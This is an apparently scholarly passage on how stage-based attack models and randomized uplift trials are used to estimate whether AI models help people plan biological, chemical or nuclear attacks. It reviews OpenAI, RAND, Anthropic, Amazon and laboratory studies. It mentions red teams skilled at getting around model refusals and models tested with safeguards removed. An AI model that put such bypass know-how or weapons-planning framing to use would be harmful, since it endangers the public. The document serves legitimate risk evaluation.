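The US Department of Homeland Security attempted a much more detailed calculation in its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006, also called the Biological Threat Risk Assessment. The department used event trees, a method borrowed from nuclear reactor safety. An event tree starts from a single event and branches at each later event into the possible outcomes. Each path through the tree is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its outcomes, each conditional on the outcomes before it.

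A committee of the National Academies' National Research Council published a review of the assessment in 2008. According to *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the tree had 17 stages, from how often terrorists start an attack to whether anyone detects it. Some stages represented a choice by the terrorists, such as the type of target, and others a chance for the authorities to detect or stop the attack.

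The department analysed 28 biological agents separately. In theory, each agent's tree could have about 350 million paths, built from 5,448 different probabilities. Many paths ended early because the terrorists failed or the authorities stopped them, and the largest tree in practice had 192,928 scenarios. A typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and would kill tens of thousands of people or more. A scenario with that probability and 50,000 deaths would add five millionths of a death to the expected total, so the result for each agent depended on adding up a great many tiny contributions.

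The probabilities came from experts, most of whom worked for one contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute. The department gave each probability a range to reflect uncertainty, and a computer drew 500 sets of values from these ranges for each agent. The committee argued that the ranges did not affect the overall distribution of deaths and that a single average for each probability would be enough. Using averages works if uncertainty about one stage is unrelated to uncertainty about the others. But if an unknown such as the skill of terrorist groups affects several stages, multiplying averages gives the wrong answer, as it did for the 10,000 groups.

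The committee also found plain errors, including one in a formula that estimated how many attacks terrorists would complete before the authorities stopped them, given that the first had succeeded. If each further attack has a 0.9 chance of evading the authorities, the correct answer is 10. The department's formula gave 1.25, and Battelle's proposed replacement gave 91. Even a correct formula would have assumed that the chances stay the same after a widely known attack, which is doubtful.

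Another problem was that the department scaled its results so that the risks of all the agents added up to 1, without disclosing the conversion factor. Readers could compare one agent with another but could not tell how large the total risk was. The committee pointed out that if better defences cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third, none of the reported figures would change.

### Attackers who respond to defences

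The committee objected most strongly to how the department treated terrorists' decisions. The department had assigned fixed probabilities to their choices, as an engineer might for the failure of a valve, but terrorists can observe defences and change their plans.

Suppose a burglar has a 0.7 chance of trying the front door and a 0.3 chance of trying the back, and gets in half the time at either. The owner fits a better front lock, which cuts the chance of entry there to 0.1. An event tree that keeps the burglar's choice probabilities fixed gives an overall chance of entry of 0.22, down from 0.5. But a burglar who notices the lock will go to the back door and still get in half the time.

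For this reason, the committee argued that analysts should derive the probabilities of terrorists' choices from a model of their aims and options, instead of asking experts for them at the start. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes several ways to do this. In a decision tree, the terrorist chooses the option with the greatest expected damage. In another method, the government first invests in defences, the terrorist then observes them and chooses the most damaging attack, and the government finally limits the damage with the resources it has already bought. For the burglary, this method would favour a moderate improvement to both doors over an excellent lock on one.

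The committee recommended exercises in which people play the terrorists, as a cheap way to find out what the defenders have overlooked. It also advised the government against basing decisions on the assessment before correcting its faults.

These alternatives assume an attacker who knows the defences and wants to cause as much damage as possible. The committee acknowledged that this assumption is cautious and that the defender would do better against an attacker with other aims. Such caution is reasonable when choosing defences but less suitable for estimating how likely an attack is, because terrorists have often had aims other than killing as many people as possible. The models also still need estimates of how likely each stage is to succeed.

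The same reasoning applies when a technology makes an attack easier. Suppose the burglar's chance of success at the back door rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while the chance at the front door stays at 0.5. If the burglar chooses each door as often as before, the overall chance rises to 0.62. But a burglar who knows about the change always uses the back door and has a 0.9 chance. An estimate of AI uplift that keeps attackers' choices fixed can therefore be too low.

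### Two estimates of nuclear terrorism

Analysts can use very similar models and get vastly different results. Matthew Bunn's *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006) gives an example in which the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack over ten years is 29 per cent. The political scientist John Mueller counted 20 obstacles that a terrorist group would have to overcome, and calculated that even with a 50 per cent chance at each, the group would have about a one in a million chance of overcoming them all.

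These figures are not directly comparable, because Bunn's covers every attempt in a decade and Mueller's covers one group's attempt. BASIC's *The P[b(j)] of Proliferation*, a commentary from a security think tank, lists some of Bunn's inputs: two plausible groups, each with a 0.3 chance per year of trying to acquire a weapon or the material for one. That makes six expected attempts in ten years. To produce a 29 per cent chance of an attack, each attempt must have about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding. Six attempts at Mueller's odds would give a chance of six in a million. Almost all of the disagreement therefore comes from the chance per attempt, which is more than 50,000 times higher in Bunn's example.

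A modest difference at each of 20 obstacles is enough to produce even this gap. If Mueller's group had an 87 per cent chance at each obstacle instead of 50 per cent, its overall chance would also be about 6 per cent. Reasonable people could easily differ by this much about a single obstacle. Michael Levi, who likewise stressed how many things could go wrong for the terrorists, gave an example with ten obstacles and an 80 per cent chance at each, which gives an overall chance of about 11 per cent. The sensitivity of the overall chance to the estimate for each obstacle is a concern for anyone who converts tests of AI models into estimates of risk, as GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does with a simple model.

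The number of obstacles is also partly a matter of convention. If an analyst splits an obstacle with a 0.5 chance of being overcome into two equal parts, each part should have a chance of about 0.71 to keep the overall probability the same. Giving each part a 0.5 chance would halve the overall probability just because the list is longer. Mueller meant fifty-fifty to be a generous assumption, and for some obstacles it may be. But the calculation is right only if 0.5 is the chance for a group that has already overcome the earlier obstacles. If 0.5 is an average that includes hopeless groups, the result is too low for the same reason as in the example of the 10,000 groups.

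A disagreement about one stage can also change the answer greatly. Bunn's calculation gives a probability of just over 3 per cent a year. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog about nuclear weapons, called the calculation plausible but would have put the probability about ten times lower, because fissile material is so hard to acquire. That would reduce the chance over ten years from 29 per cent to around 3 per cent.

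Bunn acknowledged that the uncertainties were very large, but he valued the model because it made the assumptions explicit and helped to compare policies. He also argued that even a much smaller risk would justify a broad range of precautions. In his example, the expected loss over ten years was $1.17 trillion. A risk ten times lower would still mean a loss of about $117 billion, so his case for precautions holds even if the blogger's objection is right. It fails under Mueller's odds, because six attempts with the same damage per attack would then mean an expected loss of about $24 million over the decade, which would pay for very little nuclear security.

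## How AI developers and evaluators adopted the stages

The stages entered AI evaluation in 2023 and 2024, when governments and AI companies began looking for evidence about biological misuse. In July 2023, several companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that covered biological risks. An executive order that October required the US Secretary of Defense to study how AI could increase biosecurity risks. Much of the method came from people who had worked on weapons and terrorism before language models were widely available. Its origins are easier to trace through their careers and footnotes than through any explicit acknowledgment of the 1993 reports.

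### Gryphon Scientific and OpenAI

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) divides the creation of a biological threat into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Magnification corresponds roughly to production, and formulation to weaponization. The study had 100 participants, of whom 50 were biologists with doctorates and 50 were students. Half of each group could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4, a large language model.

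OpenAI cites no source for the five stages, but it credits Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, with writing one research task for each stage and the rubrics for scoring the answers. An expert from Gryphon also did the first round of grading. Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon is one of the paper's authors.

Dividing the process into stages gave the graders specific tasks with correct answers, unlike a completely open-ended exercise. It also let OpenAI check whether GPT-4 helped more at some stages than at others. Another reason was safety, so each task concerned a different agent and process, and nobody could combine the answers into a plan for one weapon. This precaution prevented the study from testing integration, the work of making the results of one stage usable in the next. The gains the study found from GPT-4 were small and not statistically significant.

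### The biorisk chain

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, divided the process differently. Its researcher Cassidy Nelson had written the 2020 paper on risk chains with Anders Sandberg. In *Report launch*, the 2023 announcement of a study of AI and biological weapons, Nelson and Rose say they examined how AI tools affect individual steps from malicious intention to deliberate release. They hoped to be more specific about where AI might add to the risk, and so to find points where governments could intervene.

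Peppin and colleagues describe a typical "biorisk chain" that also starts with an intention, which leads to a biological idea and then to biological data. The intention can be malicious, irresponsible or misguided, so the chain covers more than attackers.

Walsh's *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) credits Sandberg and Nelson with the model behind its six steps: insight, idea, sequence, biosystem, testing and dispersal. "Insight" means forming the intent to do harm, "sequence" means biological data, and "biosystem" means creating the physical pathogen. The distinction between data and organism, which the older weapons lists lacked, is useful for studying AI because software can produce data but not, by itself, an organism.

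OpenAI also drew on this work, though not for its stages. It cited Nelson and Rose, and the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink, for the distinction between making known threats more accessible and making new ones possible. OpenAI chose to test for increased access to known threats because it considered this the more immediate risk.

### From terrorism research to Amazon

Gary Ackerman had been studying bioterrorism for about two decades when he turned to AI. In 2004 he and Kevin Moran wrote a paper on bioterrorism and threat assessment for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Commission, an international panel chaired by Hans Blix. Ackerman and colleagues list it, along with articles from 2015 and 2020, among the works they used for the first draft of their nine-category schema. In 2026 Ackerman and Brandon Behlendorf, the schema's second author, co-wrote the Amazon study with Gupta and colleagues.

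Ackerman and colleagues developed the schema because they thought existing tests of AI models were poorly organized. One well-known test had 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. A model that answers only a quarter of such a set correctly looks weak, even if that quarter covers everything needed for one task. Grouping the questions by task would reveal that ability.

The researchers in the Amazon study used a shorter list, which participants had to turn into a written plan. The chemical and biological version starts with choosing a type of weapon, an agent and a target, but the researchers made these choices for the participants and supplied a persona with a life history and a motive. The study therefore could not show whether the model helps anyone decide what kind of attack to attempt. It also left out steps such as the attacker's escape and any messages after the attack. The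 researchers advise other evaluators to state which steps they include.

The nuclear version needed a different chain and a different persona. The researchers judged that the attacker's ideology in the other scenarios did not fit the pursuit of nuclear weapons, so they replaced him with a smuggler who had ten times the budget. The graders estimated the chance of mass casualties for the other three weapon types but not for this one, because the exercise ended before any attack. A finding of no uplift in this scenario applies only to planning to smuggle nuclear material, not to whether a model could help a government make it.

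The people who made these lists also knew one another's work. GovAI thanks Ackerman, Casagrande, Nelson and Sandbrink, among others, for discussions and interviews in its report on bioterrorism. This does not show that they agreed, but similarities between their lists are weaker evidence than they would be if the groups had never been in contact.

### The lists side by side

The table compares the lists. "No" means that the list has no separate stage for the item, although a broader stage might cover it.

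| List | Stages | Intent | Target choice | Testing | Concealment | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation, release | No | No | No | No | No |
| Nelson and Rose | From malicious intention to deliberate release (the announcement names only these two ends) | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Walsh | Insight, idea, sequence, biosystem, testing, dispersal | Yes | No | Yes | No | Assessed separately |
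| Ackerman and colleagues | Decision to seek a biological weapon, target selection, agent choice, acquisition, production, weaponization, delivery, attack enhancement, operational security | Yes | Yes | Within acquisition and production | Yes, across all stages | Weighed in planning, but not a stage |
| Gupta and colleagues, chemical and biological | Choice of weapon type, agent and target; acquisition; production; weaponization; deployment; protection and evasion of defences | Supplied to participants | Supplied to participants | No | Partly | Graded, but not a stage |
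| Gupta and colleagues, nuclear | Choice of weapon type, agent and target; acquisition; transportation; border crossing; personal protection | Supplied to participants | Supplied to participants | No | Graded at each step | No |

The lists are most alike in the middle stages, obtaining materials and making the agent, and differ most in what comes before and after. These differences affect how much of an attack a test covers. Of the 1,361 questions an attacker might ask in Ackerman and colleagues' final set, 397 (29 per cent) concern the decision to seek a biological weapon, target selection, attack enhancement or concealment. OpenAI's list has no separate stage for any of these.

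Leaving out testing could matter more than one would expect from the number of questions. Walsh rates testing as one of the two steps least likely to succeed, and Montague's argument about global catastrophes depends on testing being by far the hardest step. If a future model made testing easier, an evaluator using OpenAI's five stages would have no task designed to detect the change.

The list leaves out consequences for good reasons. Walsh points out that the harm from a release depends on vaccines, public behaviour, government decisions and the weather, so it cannot be determined from the pathogen alone. A more severe disease might also prompt a stronger public health response, which would offset some of the extra harm. In the schema by Ackerman and colleagues, consequences are part of the attacker's planning, which covers intended effects when setting objectives and collateral effects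 when choosing a target.

### From capability to difference

Proliferation analysts mainly asked whether a country or group could build a weapon, while AI evaluators ask how much one additional source of help changes that ability. OpenAI made it a principle of its study to measure risk as improvement over existing resources. Earlier tests had shown that models could provide dangerous information, but researchers had mostly not checked whether people could find it without them.

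The Office of Technology Assessment had asked a similar question when it considered limits on supercomputer exports, namely how much difference one technology made to a nuclear programme. It wanted to know what a state with a budget and a workforce would lose without the technology, whereas AI evaluators usually want to know what a person with a little scientific training would gain from it.

Walsh expresses the new question most formally, by giving each attack scenario a probability and a consequence and pairing it with the same scenario plus AI. In one example, a lone actor with limited time tries to get past an obstacle, first with a search engine and then with a search engine and a chatbot. The chatbot makes no difference if the actor succeeds both times or fails both times. It raises the risk if the actor succeeds only with it, and lowers the risk if the actor succeeds only without it,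 which could happen if bad advice wasted the available time. Walsh thinks it is reasonable to assume that the chatbot increases the chance of success, but says nobody has the data to work out by how much.

Asking how much a model changes an attacker's chance of success also makes it easier to justify a short list of stages. Suppose a model doubles the chance of success at one stage from 0.1 to 0.2 and affects nothing else. The chance of completing the whole attack also doubles, however hard the other stages are, so an evaluator who only wants this ratio can ignore them. But the absolute increase in risk depends on those stages. If they have a combined 0.1 chance of success, the total rises from 0.01 to 0.02. If they have a 0.0001 chance, it rises from 0.00001 to 0.00002, an increase a thousand times smaller. Ignoring the other stages also assumes that the model doesn't affect them, which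 a test that omits them cannot establish.

Ackerman and colleagues had experts rate how much AI might help with each of the 117 tasks in their schema, and more people wrote questions for the tasks where the experts expected the most help. The writers produced 2,991 questions, from which the researchers removed duplicates, questions about terrorism in general, and questions that people could easily answer without AI. The easy questions are useless for measuring what a model adds, though a proliferation analyst would have had reason to keep them, since an attacker still needs the answers.

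*A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production Processes* (Stewart, 2024), published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, organizes the problem by kind of help rather than by stage. It lists five ways a language model might contribute: brainstorming production processes, giving technical assistance, writing code for simulations, helping to design parts, and connecting to manufacturing services. Several of these could occur at the same stage. The list makes it easier to decide what to test when a model gains a new ability, but it does not show whether that ability addresses the bottleneck.

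### Which AI tools belong to which stages

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished language models from biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data for tasks such as designing proteins. He expected language models mainly to lower barriers for people without expertise, first by providing information and later by guiding laboratory work. He thought design tools could raise the maximum possible harm. In an attack-stage model, this distinction places language models at the stages where an attacker needs information or instructions, and design tools at the stages where someone designs or alters the agent.

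Authors place that design work at different stages. Batalis treats it as an optional part of research planning, Ackerman and colleagues treat modification of the agent as an optional part of production, and Walsh discusses it under the biosystem step. The same tool could therefore count as help with planning in one study and with production in another. Whether a step is optional also matters, because a tool that improves a step most attackers would skip does little for them.

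Walsh disputes the idea that AI design tools raise the maximum possible harm. Given enough rounds of work, traditional methods could in theory find any design that an AI tool suggests, so Walsh prefers to assume, until someone shows otherwise, that both approaches can reach equally harmful results. The tool would then make success more likely by saving rounds. This simplification is reasonable for comparing scenarios but less convincing as a forecast, because traditional methods might take more rounds than any laboratory could carry out.

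The number of rounds saved is also hard to measure. Walsh cites a medical study in which a machine-learning method improved an antibody nearly 29 times as much as a traditional method did. But the team had spent more than a year developing the method, and the comparison did not count the rounds of traditional work it could have completed in that time. In a second, very similar task, the approach that had performed best in the first performed worst and did not beat the traditional method.

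Others question the mapping because language models can now operate the design tools. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience predicted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people would put biological questions to AI agents, models that can carry out tasks with software. The agents would then run several specialized tools and explain the results in ordinary language. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, likewise expects in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents will coordinate tools across whole workflows, from planning experiments to automated laboratory work. If so, a language model could contribute at the design stage without any special ability in biological design.

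*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organization RAND, tested seven leading models on the start of this process. Many of the models scored around 80 per cent when asked to choose a tool for a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic research problem. The agents could also operate two tools, including the protein-design model ESM3, on simple tasks, but most did not do so consistently. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help.

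These results weaken the assumption that only experts can use design tools, but they do not show that a novice with an agent could complete a useful design. Lee and colleagues studied only the first interactions with the tools. Some leading models often refused the riskier questions or had their answers blocked by filters, so the scores partly reflect safeguards.

The other half of the mapping, that language models provide only information at the early stages, is also disputed. University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* describes exercises in which models gave guidance on choosing an agent, operational planning and delivery, which comes near the end of the list of stages, though not detailed instructions for weaponization. Harvard's Belfer Center groups language models and open-source biological tools together as lowering barriers in the near term. Brent and McKelvey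 (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and criticize safety assessments that assume novices will fail at the physical stages because they lack tacit knowledge, the skill gained by practice.

### The cyber kill chain

The cyber kill chain originated separately from the weapons stages, though it resembles them. "Kill chain" is a military term for the steps in striking a target: find it, fix its position, track it, assign a weapon to it, engage it and assess the result. In 2011 Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin adapted the idea to protect computer networks. They divided an intrusion into reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. They mainly argued that an intruder has to complete every stage, so a defender can stop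 the attack by blocking any one of them.

The terms "weaponization" and "delivery" also appear in the weapons lists, with different meanings. In the cyber version, weaponization means packaging malicious code in a form that can reach the victim, such as a document, and delivery means sending it. The cyber version has no stage for producing a material in quantity, because software costs almost nothing to copy.

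The resemblance shows that both kinds of attack involve steps that depend on earlier ones, so the same arithmetic can describe both. It is not evidence that one list came from the other, or that a finding about AI in one field applies to the other. An attacker may lose little from a failed intrusion and can often try again the same day, whereas a failed step in making a physical weapon may use up scarce materials or attract the police.

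*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the same general structure for both fields. Its cyber model multiplies the probabilities of successive phases, but it calculates the chance of getting into a network differently because either of two methods is enough. If the methods have independent 0.3 and 0.2 chances of working, the chance of getting in is 0.44.

Cyber evaluators can let an AI agent attempt a whole attack on a practice network, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* draws on one such test, which had 32 steps. Nobody can safely or legally run an equivalent test with a biological weapon. The paper gives illustrative estimates of harm from cyberattacks, using many assumed values, but concludes that the evidence on biology is too thin to support a numerical threshold.

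## Measuring uplift at single stages and across whole sequences

To measure uplift, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, one with only the baseline tools and the other with an AI model as well. Everyone attempts the same tasks, each representing all or part of an attack stage. Graders then score the results without knowing who had the model.

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but in a small trial one group may still get more of the able participants by chance. Researchers therefore calculate a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one they found if the model had no effect. They usually call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A non-significant difference does not prove that the model has no effect, because the trial may have been too small to detect one. A trial's power is its chance of detecting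 an effect of a given size.

Trials also differ in what participants produce. In some, they write answers or attack plans, and experts judge how well these would work. In practical trials, they do laboratory work with harmless materials, and instruments measure the results. An end-to-end test runs through the whole sequence, so each step has to work with what the previous step produced.

### OpenAI's test of each stage

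OpenAI's 2024 study compared about 25 people with GPT-4 to 25 without it in each of two groups, 50 biologists and 50 students. It recorded how long participants took and how difficult they found the task, and experts graded accuracy, completeness and innovation on ten-point scales. Each task was scored for accuracy as a short chain of steps, so a participant who missed a basic step got no accuracy points for the more advanced steps that followed it.

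With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant. GPT-4 did not save time or make the tasks feel easier, and innovation scores were low in every group. OpenAI suspected part of the gain in completeness came from the model's long answers, since people who search the internet don't always record every detail they find.

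The biology experts gained more with GPT-4 than the students did, but they used a research version that answered risky questions directly, while the students used a version that could refuse. The experts' larger gain could come from their expertise, from the lack of refusals, or from chance.

The results for single stages are even harder to interpret. In magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 scored about as well as biologists without it, but this could be due to chance. The study compared two groups of people at five stages on several measures, and that many comparisons will probably produce some striking differences by luck. OpenAI also acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects.

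### RAND's attack plans

The same month, the research organization RAND published a study that asked teams for complete plans. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) formed 12 main teams of three researchers, who played malicious groups in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had a different language model. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

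Four biology experts rated each plan's biological feasibility from 1 to 9, and four security experts rated its operational feasibility on the same scale. Mouton and colleagues combined the two ratings using the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. As in a chain model, a good score in one part could not fully make up for a very low score in the other. One plan scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a geometric mean of 2.4, compared with an ordinary average of about 2.9.

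Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.64). No plan scored in the range that the researchers called satisfactory.

Results from three extra teams showed how much the members' skills and experience mattered. Two teams had little experience with biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. The third team was skilled at getting around a model's refusals and scored highest, at 5.24, but the researchers credited its biology score to careful reading of scientific papers rather than to the model. The graders also did not hold a formal discussion of its plan, a step that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

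According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the researchers concluded on publication that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. A comparison of eight teams with four cannot support such a strong claim, especially when the teams differed so much. The report itself was more careful, limiting the finding to models from the summer of 2023 and stating that the study had not measured how far those models were from being useful.

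### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic got a different result in 2025 from a trial of its Claude Opus 4 model. It reported the trial in the model's system card, a document that describes how Anthropic tested the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. "Acquiring" here means the process of obtaining a weapon, which is broader than the acquisition stage.

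Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. Gupta and colleagues reviewed earlier trials for the Amazon study and give uplift ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. They classify the statistics as descriptive. With such small groups, one or two unusually good or bad plans could change a ratio considerably.

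A plan that scores 2.5 times as many points still fails if it lacks one indispensable step, so it is not necessarily 2.5 times as likely to work. The number of critical errors is more informative here because it shows whether the model helped people avoid the mistakes that would ruin a plan.

Anthropic attributes the contrast with RAND's result to the improvement in models since 2023. This is probably part of the explanation, but the trials also differed in other ways. One of RAND's two models refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the internet, whereas Anthropic's participants had a version without safeguards. RAND's teams also had seven weeks, while Anthropic's participants had two days, and a model that mainly saves time will help more when time is short.

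Anthropic's system card also describes tests in which the model worked alone, with mixed results. Opus 4 beat the average expert score of 22.1 per cent on questions about solving problems in virology laboratories, but so had an earlier Claude model. On 33 questions about steps in making a biological weapon, Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 and the earlier model on 18. Anthropic had set 27 as its level of concern. It considered this second test unreliable because the scores depended on human graders. These questions alone would have shown no progress between the two models.

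### Amazon's study of writing and revising plans

The 2026 study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights measured a model's effect both for people who start with nothing and for people who already have a plan, a distinction the trials described so far do not make. Participants had some scientific education, usually at least one relevant college course, but no degree in the subject. The nuclear exercise had no minimum education requirement. The researchers divided participants into three groups for each weapon type.

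| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrote a plan without the model | Revised it with the model | 45 | 45 | 43 | 45 |
| B | Wrote a plan without the model | Did not take part | 47 | 45 | 42 | 44 |
| C | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part | 45 | 49 | 35 | 46 |

The last four columns give the number of red teams, the study's term for its participants. These numbers add up to 531, but the paper gives the total as 527.

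Gupta and colleagues compared Group C's plans with the first-day plans of Groups A and B to measure what they call generative uplift, the help a model gives in writing a plan from scratch. They compared Group A's plans before and after revision to measure revisionist uplift, the help a model gives in improving an existing plan.

Some of the improvement in Group A's revised plans could have come from the extra time or from looking at the plans afresh, rather than from the model. The group had four more hours to work on its plans on the second day, and no group spent that time revising without the model. A comparison group that returned for the second day with only a search engine would have separated these effects from the model's. The comparison of plans written from scratch doesn't have this problem, because every group had six hours on the first day.

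#### Scores for each element and for the whole plan

Technical experts rated each element of a plan, such as acquisition or production, for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. Operational experts, who specialized in terrorism, crime or security, rated the chance that the authorities would stop the plot during each element and the chance that the element's non-scientific part would succeed. Both groups then judged the whole plan's chance of delivering the weapon and, except in the nuclear exercise, of causing mass casualties.

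When the experts rated an element, they had to assume that all the earlier ones had succeeded, even if they had just given those elements very low scores. Their ratings are therefore the conditional probabilities that a chain model needs, and multiplying them gives a check on the score for the whole. If an expert gives each of five elements a 60 per cent chance, the product is about 8 per cent, so an overall chance of 30 per cent would contradict those ratings.

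The two groups of experts often disagreed about the plan as a whole. For the biological plans written or revised with the model, technical experts put the average chance of delivery at 7 per cent and operational experts at 25 per cent. Each group may miss some of the errors that fall within the other's expertise. To assess how reliable the plans were, the researchers used the lower figure.

#### The decision rule

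Material uplift required a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of a measure's range (one point on the accuracy and completeness scales, or ten percentage points on the probability scales). The gain had to appear on the same measure both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans.

The researchers also made the significance test stricter to allow for the number of measures. If an evaluator tests 20 measures of a useless model at the 5 per cent level, on average one will look significant by chance. To prevent this, the researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent among the tests. The correction also makes the study more likely to miss a real but moderate gain at a single stage.

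A gain on any one measure was enough for a finding of material uplift, so the finding does not mean that the whole plan became more likely to work. The model may have improved a stage that was not the bottleneck.

The study's one finding of material uplift, in the radiological domain, does not clearly meet this rule. Gupta and colleagues mention significant gains only in the technical scores of plans written from scratch, but the rule also required gains in revised plans. Elsewhere they call the radiological result "slightly above" the threshold. The finding is better read as a warning that justified Amazon's added safeguards than as a precise measurement.

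The whole-plan ratings suggest that it may matter when people get the model. Technical experts put the average chance of delivery at 28 per cent for radiological plans written with the model and 17 per cent for plans that people first wrote alone and revised with it. People may become attached to their first idea and use the model only to polish it. But this explanation is a guess, because the two sets of plans came from different people.

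In the chemical domain, by contrast, the model improved the operational side of revised plans to nearly the required level but did not improve their science. In at least one domain, the researchers found significant changes in opposite directions for new and revised plans. A study that tested only new plans or only revised plans could have reached the wrong general conclusion.

### From answers to laboratory work

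A model can help people give better answers without making them much better at hands-on work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the most involved. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

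Early practical trials were too small to show whether such gains carry over to a laboratory. In 2024, Anthropic tested eight people on basic procedures and found no evidence of uplift. Even the participants without Claude did surprisingly well, which left little room for the model to help. Gupta and colleagues list another pilot with five people in each group. Its results tended to favour the group with AI, but it was also underpowered.

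*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with 153 novices. Participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or gave them written procedures.

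The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Hong and colleagues treated cell growth, DNA assembly and virus production as the core sequence because together they resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They registered completion of all three as the main outcome before the trial began.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent; p = 0.759). The data were compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters, raising it to about 2.6 times its value, or having any effect in between.

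The results for individual tasks were more favourable to the models. People with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger and statistically significant. People with models also completed this task about six days sooner.

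DNA assembly was the exception. The models could give participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with access to models made their first materials request sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

Few people completed the tasks, so Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that, for a typical task, access to language models multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and lower values, which would mean that access reduced the chance of success. The estimate is also less reliable than one from a planned test, because the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had succeeded.

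Participants who used the models more were not more successful at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, belief that the models were helping fell among participants with access, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Why help with tasks may not produce completed sequences

If an AI model multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three tasks, a simple chain model would predict nearly three times as many completed sequences. Hong and colleagues' statistical model instead estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. An average effect across tasks does not apply equally to each, and in this trial the AI models did not improve results in DNA assembly.

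A simplified calculation shows how measuring only completion of the whole sequence can hide help with an easier task. Suppose the chances of completing three tasks are 60, 15 and 70 per cent. About 6.3 per cent of people will complete all three. If a model raises the first chance to 75 per cent, the total rises to about 7.9 per cent. In a group of 77, about one more person will complete all three tasks, although 11 or 12 more will complete the first.

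The real increase would probably be even smaller, because someone who needs a model's help to keep cells alive may also be more likely to fail at DNA assembly.

Some people also made progress that wasn't included in the final count. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of people with models than without them reached each of the steps except completing DNA assembly. The models helped people get started and go further, but often not far enough to finish within eight weeks. With more time, people with models might have completed more tasks, or they might have stopped at the same obstacle.

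The trial was also too small, because the task proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, but the control group's actual rate was 6.6 per cent. At that rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, to a completion rate of about 12.3 per cent. Roughly a quarter of such trials would have missed even a tripling, to about 17.4 per cent.

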